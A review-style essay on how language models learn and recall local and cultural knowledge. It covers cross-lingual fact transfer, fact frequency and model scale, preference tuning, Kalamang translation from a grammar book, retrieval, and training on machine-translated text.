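Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing 400 people, each with a Polish name, birth and death dates and a home city. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about all 400 people in one language and about half of them in a second language, then asked about the other half in the second language. They tested six language pairs: English with French, Italian, Polish, Chinese and Japanese, and Polish with Czech.

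The models had learned these facts in English to a set standard of accuracy, but even the best result for English paired with another language was below 50%. Llama with 8 billion parameters answered 46.8% of the questions correctly in French, 46.1% in Italian, 27.9% in Polish, 26.6% in Chinese and 14.9% in Japanese. The models therefore failed to recall facts they had learned, even though the questions were simple and the answers were dates and city names.

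Lasik and colleagues repeated the test with versions of the model that other developers had each trained further on one language. The Polish version scored 42.4% in Polish, compared with the original's 27.9%, and the Japanese version scored 18.8% in Japanese, compared with 14.9%. The Chinese version did no better than the original. The additional Polish text could not have contained facts about invented people, yet it apparently made facts learned in English easier to recall in Polish. Part of the gain may have come from the model's greater familiarity with Polish names and cities.

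Native text can therefore supply facts that a model has no other way to learn, and it can help a model use facts it learned elsewhere. Almost any good text in the language might be enough for the second purpose.

Training on translated sentences and instructions also raised the scores of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by more than 70% in Polish and Chinese, but it did not help one with 1 billion. Lasik and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and teaching a model facts by fine-tuning may produce different results from teaching them in pretraining.

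### Why rare facts need many mentions

Each mention of a fact changes a model's parameters only slightly, and text on other subjects then changes them again. As a result, a model usually cannot answer a question about a fact that appeared only once in its training text.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on English trivia questions varies with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate the number of useful documents, because only a third of a sample the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

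People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about obscure things, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the full text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but barely changed it on questions that had few, because the model could hardly answer those to begin with. A model of that size might learn almost nothing about a local custom from a handful of documents.

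Another general web crawl adds little, because it mostly repeats facts already in a model's training data. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large English collections and found that the facts common in one were common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A regional archive could add much more per page if it covers things that rarely appear in web crawls.

Larger models need fewer mentions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly works on 24 topics and checked whether the works were real, correctly described and relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

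quality = σ(1.48 × log P + 0.46 × log S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, the logarithms are to base 10, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The table shows what it predicts.

| Publications on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
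| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

According to these constants, ten times as much text on a topic improves recall about as much as doubling the size of the model. This comparison probably understates the value of repeating a single fact, because a topic with more publications also has more facts to remember. The formula explains only 60% of the variation, and it is based on English scholarly references, not on customs or place names.

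Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store far more facts than it has independent directions in its internal space, so facts overlap and interfere with each other. More mentions strengthen a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. The model can recall a fact once its signal stands out enough, so the most frequently mentioned facts become available first. Larger models recalled less famous works. The median citation count of the real works they named fell from 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 806 for the version with 405 billion.

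*LMEnt* (2025) tracked mentions of people, places and things through a model's training and found that frequency alone does not determine which facts the model learns and forgets. When a fact appears in training may also matter. That could be one reason Latxa learned so much about the Basque Country from a few billion tokens of Basque at the end of training, though nobody has tested this explanation on Latxa.

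### Missing facts and forgotten ones

A model may answer a question about a region wrongly because it cannot recall a fact it has stored, rather than because it lacks text about the region. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original article up to the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the answer. Then they asked four questions without the article, two that asked for the answer and two that worked backwards from it. A model had to get all four right to count as knowing the fact.

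GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without time to reason, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Wikipedia is a favourable source because developers almost always train on it, so these percentages don't apply to facts found only in obscure sources such as parish newsletters. The test could also count some correct guesses as stored facts, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the context.

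The language of a question can block recall in the same way. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) asked several models questions that need local knowledge, both in the original language and in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1% in Korean and 67.6% in English on the same questions about Korea. Like the commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested, it could recall many facts in Korean that it failed to produce in English. Telling it to think in Korean and answer in English raised its English score only to 69.3%.

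Poor translation probably explains part of that difference, since Kang and Kim used Google Translate. In the Basque experiment, machine translation from Basque lowered Latxa's accuracy on the local questions to 46.3%, from 62.6% in the professional English version. With the professional version, Claude 3 Opus scored about 71% to 72% in both Basque and English.

Each of these failures has a different remedy:

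| What went wrong | What tests show | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No training text contains the fact | The model fails in every language, even with helpful context | Text that contains the fact |
| Too little text mentions it | The same | More mentions, or a larger model |
| The model learned it in another language | It succeeds in one language and fails in the other | Training that connects the languages, including native text on other subjects |
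| The model stored it but cannot find it | It succeeds with the original context and fails on a direct question | Time to reason, or better fine-tuning |

A model needs new data about a fact only if its training text lacks that fact or mentions it too rarely. If a model can answer questions about a Korean custom in Korean but not in English, buying more articles about the custom is a poor way to fix the English answers. Tests alone cannot show whether a fact is missing from the training text or just too rare, so someone has to search the text. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models, but developers can, and they could also check what a local archive would add before paying for it.

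Many of the facts that models miss may be hard to find anywhere. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web for answers to 50 local Basque questions that both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had answered incorrectly. They report finding no answer for 16 of them, although their counts add up to 60 questions instead of 50. Some of the questions were flawed. The right answer to some had changed over time, and one, which asks how many species of echidna exist, isn't about local knowledge. Others asked for facts such as the number of dance championships held each year in the northern Basque Country, which may appear in a printed programme that never went online.

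### What larger models have changed

As models grow, a larger share of their mistakes comes from failing to recall facts they have stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of Wikipedia facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Over the same range, the share it had stored but could not recall grew. In the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested, these recall failures caused most of the errors.

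Reasoning before answering recovers many of the facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly, even though the questions need no logical steps. It lowered the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could not recall to 11% or 12%. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model had not stored. Longer reasoning can therefore help a model make better use of the local text it has seen, but it rarely makes up for missing text.

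Large general models have also caught up on some local knowledge. On BertaQA's local questions, asked in Basque, Claude 3 Opus scored 71.3% and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have learned more from the same Basque text or seen more of it. The adapted Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 77.7%, and GPT-4o scored 74.8%. These general models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

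Increasing a model's size helps least with the rarest subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on publications about climate change and 0.43 on those about rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Adding text on such a subject should take far fewer resources, if the text exists.

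It is less clear whether scale improves transfer between languages. Oji and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues, which found that larger models recall more facts overall but are not much better at using them in another language. That study compared finished models without controlling their training text. Removing chosen facts from the training text of a much larger model would give a firmer answer, but the experiment would be expensive, and Oji and colleagues leave it to others.

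## What small, targeted local data can do

Developers who cannot get billions of tokens of local text can still fine-tune a model on a few thousand local examples, or leave it unchanged and give it local material when someone asks a question. Both cost far less than continued pretraining, but they improve different kinds of competence.

### Native speakers' preferences

In preference tuning, people rate several answers to the same question. Training then makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely and answers like the lower-rated ones less likely. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Its 3,490 questions include 646 that native speakers wrote about social norms and everyday life. Native speakers then rated 31,700 answers, most of them from nine language models, on a scale from 1 to 10.

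Guo and colleagues set aside 150 questions per culture for testing. They trained four open models on the best and worst answers to the remaining questions (1,513 for Chinese, 644 for Arabic and 757 for Japanese). GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers, and its grades correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93). The table shows average scores before and after training on questions asked in each culture's own language.

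| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

General preference datasets usually helped less, even though some were many times larger, so the gains did not come merely from more fine-tuning. With the number of examples held equal, an even mix of questions about the home culture and foreign cultures worked best.

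Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preference tuning can help. The average scores only partly support this. Llama and Mistral started at similar levels in Chinese, but Llama gained 1.1 points and Mistral less than 0.1. The scores by subject fit better. Llama's score on everyday Chinese common sense rose from 3.93 to 5.56, while Mistral's score on specific things in Chinese culture, such as dishes or festivals, fell from 3.03 to 2.43. In Japanese, both Llama and Qwen got worse at questions about language, proverbs and slang. Each subject score comes from only 30 questions, so small changes mean little.

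The Japanese results also cover Swallow, a family of models that Japanese researchers made by continuing to pretrain Llama, Gemma and Mistral on Japanese text and then fine-tuning them. The Swallow versions scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than the originals, and preference tuning added another 0.1 to 0.4. On language, proverbs and slang, preference tuning alone lowered Llama's score from 1.97 to 1.67, while the Swallow version scored 4.63, or 5.40 with preference tuning. Rated examples seem to help a model choose well among things it has already learned from text, but they are a poor substitute for that text.

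Training on written answers instead of ratings often lowered scores. Gemma's Japanese score fell from 5.09 to 3.49, and Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40. Training on a general set of instructions and answers caused similar drops. These models had already been fine-tuned extensively, and learning to imitate a small new set of answers probably undid some of that.

A much larger set of examples can achieve less if it contains little that is local. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) took a general fine-tuning set of English prompts translated into 66 other languages and kept only the examples that touched on culture. That left 474,800 examples, more than a hundred times the number of questions in *CARE*. Further training a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model on them raised its score on a test of social norms by 0.2 points, but lowered its *BLEnD* score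 by 0.8 points and its mathematics score by 5. Sahu and colleagues suspect that examples written or chosen for their cultural content would work better.

In a second experiment, they kept the whole set and labelled each example with details such as its topic, region and type of cultural content. Training with these labels gave 73.4% accuracy on social norms, compared with 65.4% for the same examples without labels, but the *BLEnD* score fell by a point. Labelling existing examples may therefore improve a model's grasp of norms without any new local text, though not its knowledge of everyday facts.

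Local fine-tuning data can also help a model recognise prejudice. In *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), training on a Dutch instruction dataset raised Qwen's score for detecting Dutch stereotypes from 0.208 to 0.310, which is still low.

### Survey answers as training data

Opinion surveys offer ready-made data on values. *CultureLLM* (2024) rewrote 50 of the 294 questions in the World Values Survey as questions and answers for fine-tuning. The survey is based on interviews with about 1,200 adults in most countries, and they represent the population much better than a handful of annotators can. But how people rate the importance of family on a scale from 1 to 4 is weak evidence of what they would do in a particular situation.

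Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, used this kind of data to fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each of ten cultures. They then asked each copy whether texts from its culture were offensive, and scored the answers with F1, which is out of 100 and penalises both missed offences and false alarms. The average score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for a version of Llama 3.1 with no earlier fine-tuning, but fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for a version already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Both versions gave fewer unusable answers after the cultural fine-tuning, so part of the first version's gain came from learning to answer in the requested form rather than from learning a culture's values.

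Adilazuarda and colleagues also checked whether each version did best on its own culture, using the measure

D = (1/n) × Σ M_ii / max_j M_ji,

where n is the number of cultures and M_ji is the score of the version trained for culture j on texts from culture i. If the Korean version scores 36 on Korean texts and the best version scores 40, Korea contributes 0.9. With survey data alone, D was 0.76 for the instruction-following Llama, which means that a culture's own version scored on average 24% below the best one.

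They interpret a low D as a sign that survey training flattens the differences between cultures, but ten identical models would get a perfect score of 1. A low D shows instead that training on Korean survey answers does not reliably produce the best model for Koreans. The survey data itself provides better evidence of flattening. When Adilazuarda and colleagues plotted it, Arab and Chinese answers formed separate clusters, but those from many other cultures overlapped. This agrees with the high correlations between countries that Rystrøm and colleagues found.

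Survey training also affected answers to factual questions. The instruction-following Llama's average on MMLU fell from 45.4 to 42.8. The other Llama's scores were erratic, with 48.7 for the Bangladeshi version and 19.7 for the Turkish one. Training on survey answers about values is unlikely to have erased that much biology and chemistry from one version and not from another, so it probably changed how the models answered questions as well as what they could recall.

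Adding short stories about acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in different countries worked better for Llama. It raised D to 0.89, the score on offensive texts to 40.9 and the MMLU score to 50.4. The stories made little difference for Qwen2.5, which was already better at judging offensive texts. Adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama's D back to 0.76. Examples of behaviour in specific situations therefore seem more useful than survey answers for teaching norms, at least to weaker models.

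### Translating Kalamang from one book

A developer can also put reference material into the prompt. The model uses it for that one answer, and its parameters do not change. The best-known test used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that has "virtually no written corpus", according to *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026). In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and asked them to translate new sentences.

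*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the chrF scores for translation into Kalamang. chrF compares short sequences of characters in a translation with those in a human one and gives a score from 0 to 100. The early model scored 45.8, and a linguist who did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same materials scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1. It looked as if a model could learn a language from a grammar book about as well as a trained person could.

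In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book had helped. They separated its translated examples from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to a smaller Gemini model. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also takes word order into account.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
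|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Example sentences, word list and more sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of the improvement in scores. The explanations helped somewhat on their own, perhaps because they also contain Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the material.

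This suggests using methods that need less text or computing. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini only examples that resembled the words in the sentence it had to translate, it scored 38.9 translating into Kalamang, using less than 1% as much text as the whole book. They also spent an hour on one graphics processor fine-tuning a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's example sentences. That model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the book, but only 28.6 translating into English.

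A grammar book helps much less with a language the model has already been trained on. It made almost no difference to Gemini's scores in Nepali, and it lowered the score for English-to-Guarani translation from 26.6 to 22.2.

Training can make a model better at using such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on varieties of Romansh and seven other languages. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, passages of grammar, and the reward was higher the closer the model's translation came to a human one. Its chrF score on Kalamang, which was not among the training languages, rose from 25.6 to 34.6. Models trained and tested without the dictionary entries reached only 26.3, and those without the translated sentences reached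 27.3. Leaving out the grammar passages lowered the score only to 33.2.

This training raised the average score on five languages that the model had not practised from 18 to 27, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same translations lowered it to 9. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on the varieties of Romansh that the model had practised, scoring 60 against 52. A language with a few thousand translated sentences may therefore gain more from ordinary fine-tuning, while one with almost none has to rely on a model that can use a dictionary well.

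Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak around Lake Chad, was a harder test. Shaw and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a dictionary and 2,001 translated sentences from a 373-page grammar. GPT-4.1 scored 56.7 in Kalamang with the same kind of material, but in Kanuri it scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a language course, 24.3 on sentences about health and humanitarian aid, and 19.2 on other new sentences. Scores in different languages are only roughly comparable, but the Kalamang results probably overstated how well the method works, because the two test sets had just 50 short, easy sentences each.

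Native speakers compared the Kanuri translations with human ones without knowing which was which. Shaw and colleagues converted their choices to a scale on which 100 means they preferred the two equally often. GPT-4.1 scored at most 15 for naturalness and at most 35 for meaning, which an English speaker judged after Kanuri speakers had translated the sentences back. One sentence advising people to stay away from anyone shouting in public came back as advice about a person who "constantly investigates where meetings are being held". A linguist using the grammar and dictionary did about as badly, so the weakness lay largely in the reference works.

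The native speakers also noticed immediately that some words in the reference material came from other dialects, although its compilers had meant it to cover only one. A dictionary and example sentences can give a model a basic command of a language, but it needs far more text to speak fluently and handle dialect.

### Looking up local facts

In retrieval, software searches a collection for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tested this on Latin American culture with 5,848 articles from Spanish Wikipedia and one multiple-choice question about each. A model with 3 billion parameters answered 60.2% correctly by itself and 93.4% when given the five most relevant passages. In a smaller test on Portuguese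 articles about literature, its score rose from 53.4% to 93.2%.

By comparison, continued pretraining on 297 billion tokens left Latam-GPT only 1.9 points ahead of Llama 3.1 on the local questions in Araujo's test. The two studies used different questions, and Poulenard and colleagues made retrieval easy by always including the article with the answer in their collection. Still, if an archive contains the facts that users ask about, making it searchable may help a model answer local questions more than training on it would. But the model has to read the language well. In *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026), retrieval narrowed some gaps in cultural knowledge, but the model still did worse in languages with little training text, such as Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese.

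In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) connected a small Gemini model to Google Search and asked it multiple-choice questions in English about ten countries. Search raised its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. For example, the model chose Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team without search, but correctly chose Ethiopian Coffee with it. A purpose-built collection of cultural facts raised accuracy to only 62.9% at best, partly because it lacked many of the facts needed to answer the questions.

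Search made the same model more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype when it should have said it was unsure. People from the ten countries also rated how culturally informed the model's stories were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between stories written with and without search. The model sometimes summarised the search results instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. Even so, the result suggests that looking up facts about a country does not make a model write like someone who lives there.

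Newer systems can search repeatedly and follow links, but they still miss a lot. The best system in *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) answered 31.7% of 423 questions in 13 languages. For about 58% of the questions, none of five models with web search could give the answer. The questions are difficult by design, and the evidence is often in videos, recordings or scanned documents. *CocoonBench* (2026) tested ten systems on questions that require searching in more than one language. The systems often failed to search in the necessary languages or to connect what they found. In *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), web search raised GPT-5's score on questions about videos from different cultures from 42.2 to only 44.8. The gain was small mainly because the model did not recognise what the videos showed.

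Search works worst for things that local people take for granted. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which *CARE* questions they could answer without looking anything up. They also searched Google for each question and graded the best of the top ten pages as they would a model's answer. The table compares these results for Chinese culture with the scores of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that answered without search.

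| Subject | Questions locals could answer | Best web page | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific things, such as dishes or festivals | 50% | 5.63 | 8.96 |
| Opinions about them | 53% | 4.53 | 9.30 |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56% | 6.53 | 9.30 |
| Social norms | 96% | 2.69 | 9.03 |
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 2.90 | 9.23 |

Web pages scored lowest on norms and common sense, which nearly every local knew. Pages rarely answer a question as directly as a model does, but that lowers their scores on every subject and does not explain why they did so much worse on these two. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both and may have learned these customs from its fine-tuning or from many texts that mention them in passing. A search has to find a page that spells the custom out. For unwritten norms, a large amount of ordinary native text may therefore be more useful than a searchable archive.

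Training and search can't supply knowledge that people pass on only by speech or practice. Poulenard and colleagues found 1,306 Wikipedia articles on Latin American music but only 140 on crafts, and they note that Wikipedia covers oral and craft traditions poorly. For such subjects, someone has to interview the people who have this knowledge and record what they say.

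## Translated text as a substitute

A developer who needs billions of tokens in a language can produce them by machine-translating English text. For many smaller languages, the largest open collections of training text now consist of such translations.

### From English pages to training text

Developers first choose which English text to translate. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) used 155 million documents, or about 100 billion tokens, drawn at random from the best-rated part of Nemotron-CC, a filtered collection of web pages. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the same amount from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. English has so much text that developers can throw most of it away and still have enough, but filtering Maltese web pages as strictly would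 leave hardly anything.

Small specialised translators, with as few as 75 million parameters, need little computing power but usually handle one sentence at a time, so they can misidentify what a pronoun refers to. A large language model can translate long passages or whole documents but needs much more computing power. Idahl and colleagues used both kinds. Their larger translators took about 3.1 million processor hours, more than training Llama 4 Maverick took, though on an older type of processor.

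Developers then discard bad translations. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) dropped every document with a sentence that more than doubled in length when translated, which can mean that the translation contains repeated or invented text. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, Nvidia and AI4Bharat (2026) also checked the meaning. Google's Gemma 4 translated English documents into 12 Indian languages, compared each translation with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. Translations that scored below 75 were redone using a list of their errors, and the team discarded those that failed again. Second attempts make up 5% of the final Hindi text and 36% of the Kannada text. However, Gemma 4 was judging its own work, and when the team planted errors in translations, it was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English.

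The developer can then train on the translations like any other text, from scratch or in continued pretraining, with or without native text alongside.

### What translation leaves behind

Linguists call the systematic differences between translated and original writing "translationese". Machine translations tend to follow the sentence structure of the original and use a less varied vocabulary. They also lose idioms. "It's raining cats and dogs" might be translated literally into Danish, or as a plain statement that it is raining heavily, but it will rarely become the Danish idiom "it's raining shoemakers' apprentices".

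Translated text also keeps its foreign subject matter. A page that tells readers to dial 911 in an emergency, for example, still gives the wrong number for Denmark after translation. Idahl and colleagues note that their English source is weighted towards factual, formal writing over speech, dialect and local matters, so the translations are too.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, measured how translated text affects models by using translations into English, the reverse of the usual direction. English has good tests and plenty of original text for comparison. Kunz trained small English models, some on original English web pages and others on translations from one of 24 languages. The results are reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were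 choosing among 15 equally likely ones.

A model trained on a gigabyte of original English reached a perplexity of 15.3 on unseen web pages, while the best model trained on the same amount of translated text, which came from Swedish, reached 21.0. On a grammar test, they scored 75.4% and 74.4%. The model trained on translations therefore learned most of the grammar but a narrower range of language. A 100-megabyte sample of the original English contained about 836,000 different words, while equal samples translated from other languages contained 350,000 to 611,000.

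Part of the difference in perplexity probably comes from subject matter, since Swedish websites cover different things from English ones. The original English also came from the same collection as the test pages. On news articles from a separate source, the gap was smaller, with a perplexity of 11.8 for original English and 13.3 for the best translations. But machines translate into English better than into most other languages, so Kunz expects translations into smaller languages to do worse.

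Variety in the English source also matters. Velasco and Roque had a language model simplify their English text before translation, hoping plainer sentences would produce fewer errors. This cut the number of different words by a quarter, and the resulting models were worse at predicting native text.

### Matching native text with fewer tokens

*MultiSynt/MT*, released in July 2026, contains about 4.8 trillion tokens of translated text in 36 languages. It has 178 billion tokens of Maltese, compared with 1 billion in HPLT 3.0, a large open collection of native web text. For German, HPLT 3.0 is larger, with 609 billion tokens to MultiSynt/MT's 112 billion. All 36 languages are translated from the same 155 million English documents, so a model trained on several of them gets much of the same content in each.

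Idahl and colleagues trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either translations or native text from an earlier version of HPLT. They averaged the results over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations matched the final score of the native-text models after about 28 billion tokens, or 72% fewer. After all 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher in relative terms. The team trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

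The English pages had passed a much stricter quality filter than the native ones, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain all of the gain. To separate the effect of quality from that of origin, they would have to translate English pages of ordinary quality or filter the native text as strictly as the English. Developers benefit either way, because good English text is available and equally good Maltese text is not. But if quality explains the gain, well-written native text might do as well as the translations, or better.

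The quality of the translator made little difference to the scores. Native speakers had rated the larger translators well above the small ones, yet Swedish models trained on text from either group did equally well on the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found much the same when they compared a specialised sentence-by-sentence translator with a general language model. On tests in four languages, models trained on the specialised translator's output averaged 47.2%, and those trained on the general model's output averaged 46.7%.

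Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how well a model writes. Idahl and colleagues therefore had their models continue 100 unfinished sentences in each of five languages, and a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, judged which continuations were more fluent. This time, the models trained on translations ranked in the same order as the translators that produced their training text. DeepSeek rated all of these models at least as fluent as the one trained on native text.

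In 482 blind comparisons, by contrast, human judges preferred the native-text model more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, but the translated-text models more often in Norwegian Bokmål. Half of the judgments were for Swedish and only 20 for Spanish, so the result is preliminary. Still, it is a reason not to rely on a language model alone to judge whether text sounds natural.

The clearest advantage for native text appeared in Norwegian. Idahl and colleagues used *NorEval*, a human-made Norwegian benchmark, to compare two models trained on native text with two trained on translations. The native-text models were better at completing idioms and at answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk. They also averaged higher across all 33 versions of the *NorEval* tasks. However, the translated-text models moved ahead later in training on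 Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science.

These results are harder to attribute to source quality, because the models trained on translated text had the better source and still did worse on idioms and quiz questions. Their disadvantage on idioms also stayed about the same throughout training, so more translated text of the same kind would probably not have removed it.

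### Native text after translated text

Velasco and Roque tested whether translated text can make a small amount of native text more useful. They pretrained models on English text translated into Indonesian or Tamil, then continued pretraining them on native text. For comparison, they trained other models on native text alone. Before the sentiment, inference and toxicity tests, they fine-tuned every model on examples of the task translated from English. The table shows how their largest models, with 774 million parameters, scored on tests that were not translations.

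| | Native text only | Translated text only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indonesian training tokens** | 4.3 billion | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion + 1 billion |
| Grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Sentiment of reviews and posts | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Inference between sentences | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Toxicity | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| **Tamil training tokens** | 5 billion | 4.8 billion | 4.8 billion + 2.5 billion |
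| Grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Sentiment of reviews and posts | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Inference between sentences | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |

In both Indonesian and Tamil, models trained on translations and then on native text had a lower loss than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. In Tamil, they even had a lower loss than a model trained on twice as much native text. This is surprising because the Tamil translator was very weak, with a BLEU score of 4.6 compared with 38.7 for the Indonesian one. BLEU tends to be low for languages like Tamil, which pack a lot of grammar into single words, but 4.6 is still poor. The models seem to have learned something even from poor Tamil translations that helped them when they then trained on native text.

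Repeating the native text might have worked just as well, but Velasco and Roque did not test this. Their native-only models went through the text once, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes help nearly as much as fresh text. Under the formula for effective data with λ = 1/16, three passes over 2.5 billion tokens of Tamil would count as about 7.2 billion fresh tokens. That is more than the 5 billion tokens used to train the model that the mixed model outperformed, and it would take about as much training as the translated and native text together.

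The sentiment and inference scores may also overstate the value of translated text. All the models learned these tasks from translated examples, and some had already trained on the same translator's output, so the phrasing of the examples resembled their earlier training data.

Models trained on translated text were worse at recognising hateful or abusive Indonesian, despite the same possible advantage. Velasco and Roque report a gap of 3 to 11 points. Across all three model sizes, the gap was 8 to 10 points for models trained only on translations and 3 to 6 points for those that then got a billion native tokens. Those tokens closed between a third and two thirds of the gap. The rest may remain because the native-only models had more than four times as much native text. Translated text did not make up for the missing native text, probably because English pages contain few or no Indonesian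 insults.

These models are tiny by current standards, and a larger multilingual model might gain less from translated text. The content of that text comes from English, and a large model can already apply much of what it learned in English to other languages. For instance, the 70-billion-parameter Llama hardly improved in academic subjects when HiTZ trained it further on Basque.

Nvidia and AI4Bharat started with models already trained extensively on English, mathematics and code. They continued pretraining them on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. They varied the source of the Indian-language text and ran several tests, including MILU, which contains questions from Indian exams.

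| Indian-language text | MILU score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 47.1 |
| An older collection of translated Wikipedia and related pages | 60.8 |
| Native web pages and PDFs | 61.7 to 62.1 |
| A mixture of both | 63.3 |

Almost any text in the languages brought most of the gain, and native text was only about a point better than translations. This seems to conflict with the Norwegian results. One possible reason is that Indian exams also cover general subjects. Another is that a lot of English writing is about India, so text translated from English can still be about the region, while there may be much less English text about Norwegian television and folklore.

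When Nvidia and AI4Bharat added their own new translations to native text, the MILU score was another 1.3 points higher than with a mixture of public collections. The score on a translated test of school mathematics rose from 67.7 to 75.7. The English source included a good deal of mathematics, but they suggest that Indian-language training may also help the models use mathematics learned in English. They trained only once on each mixture, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

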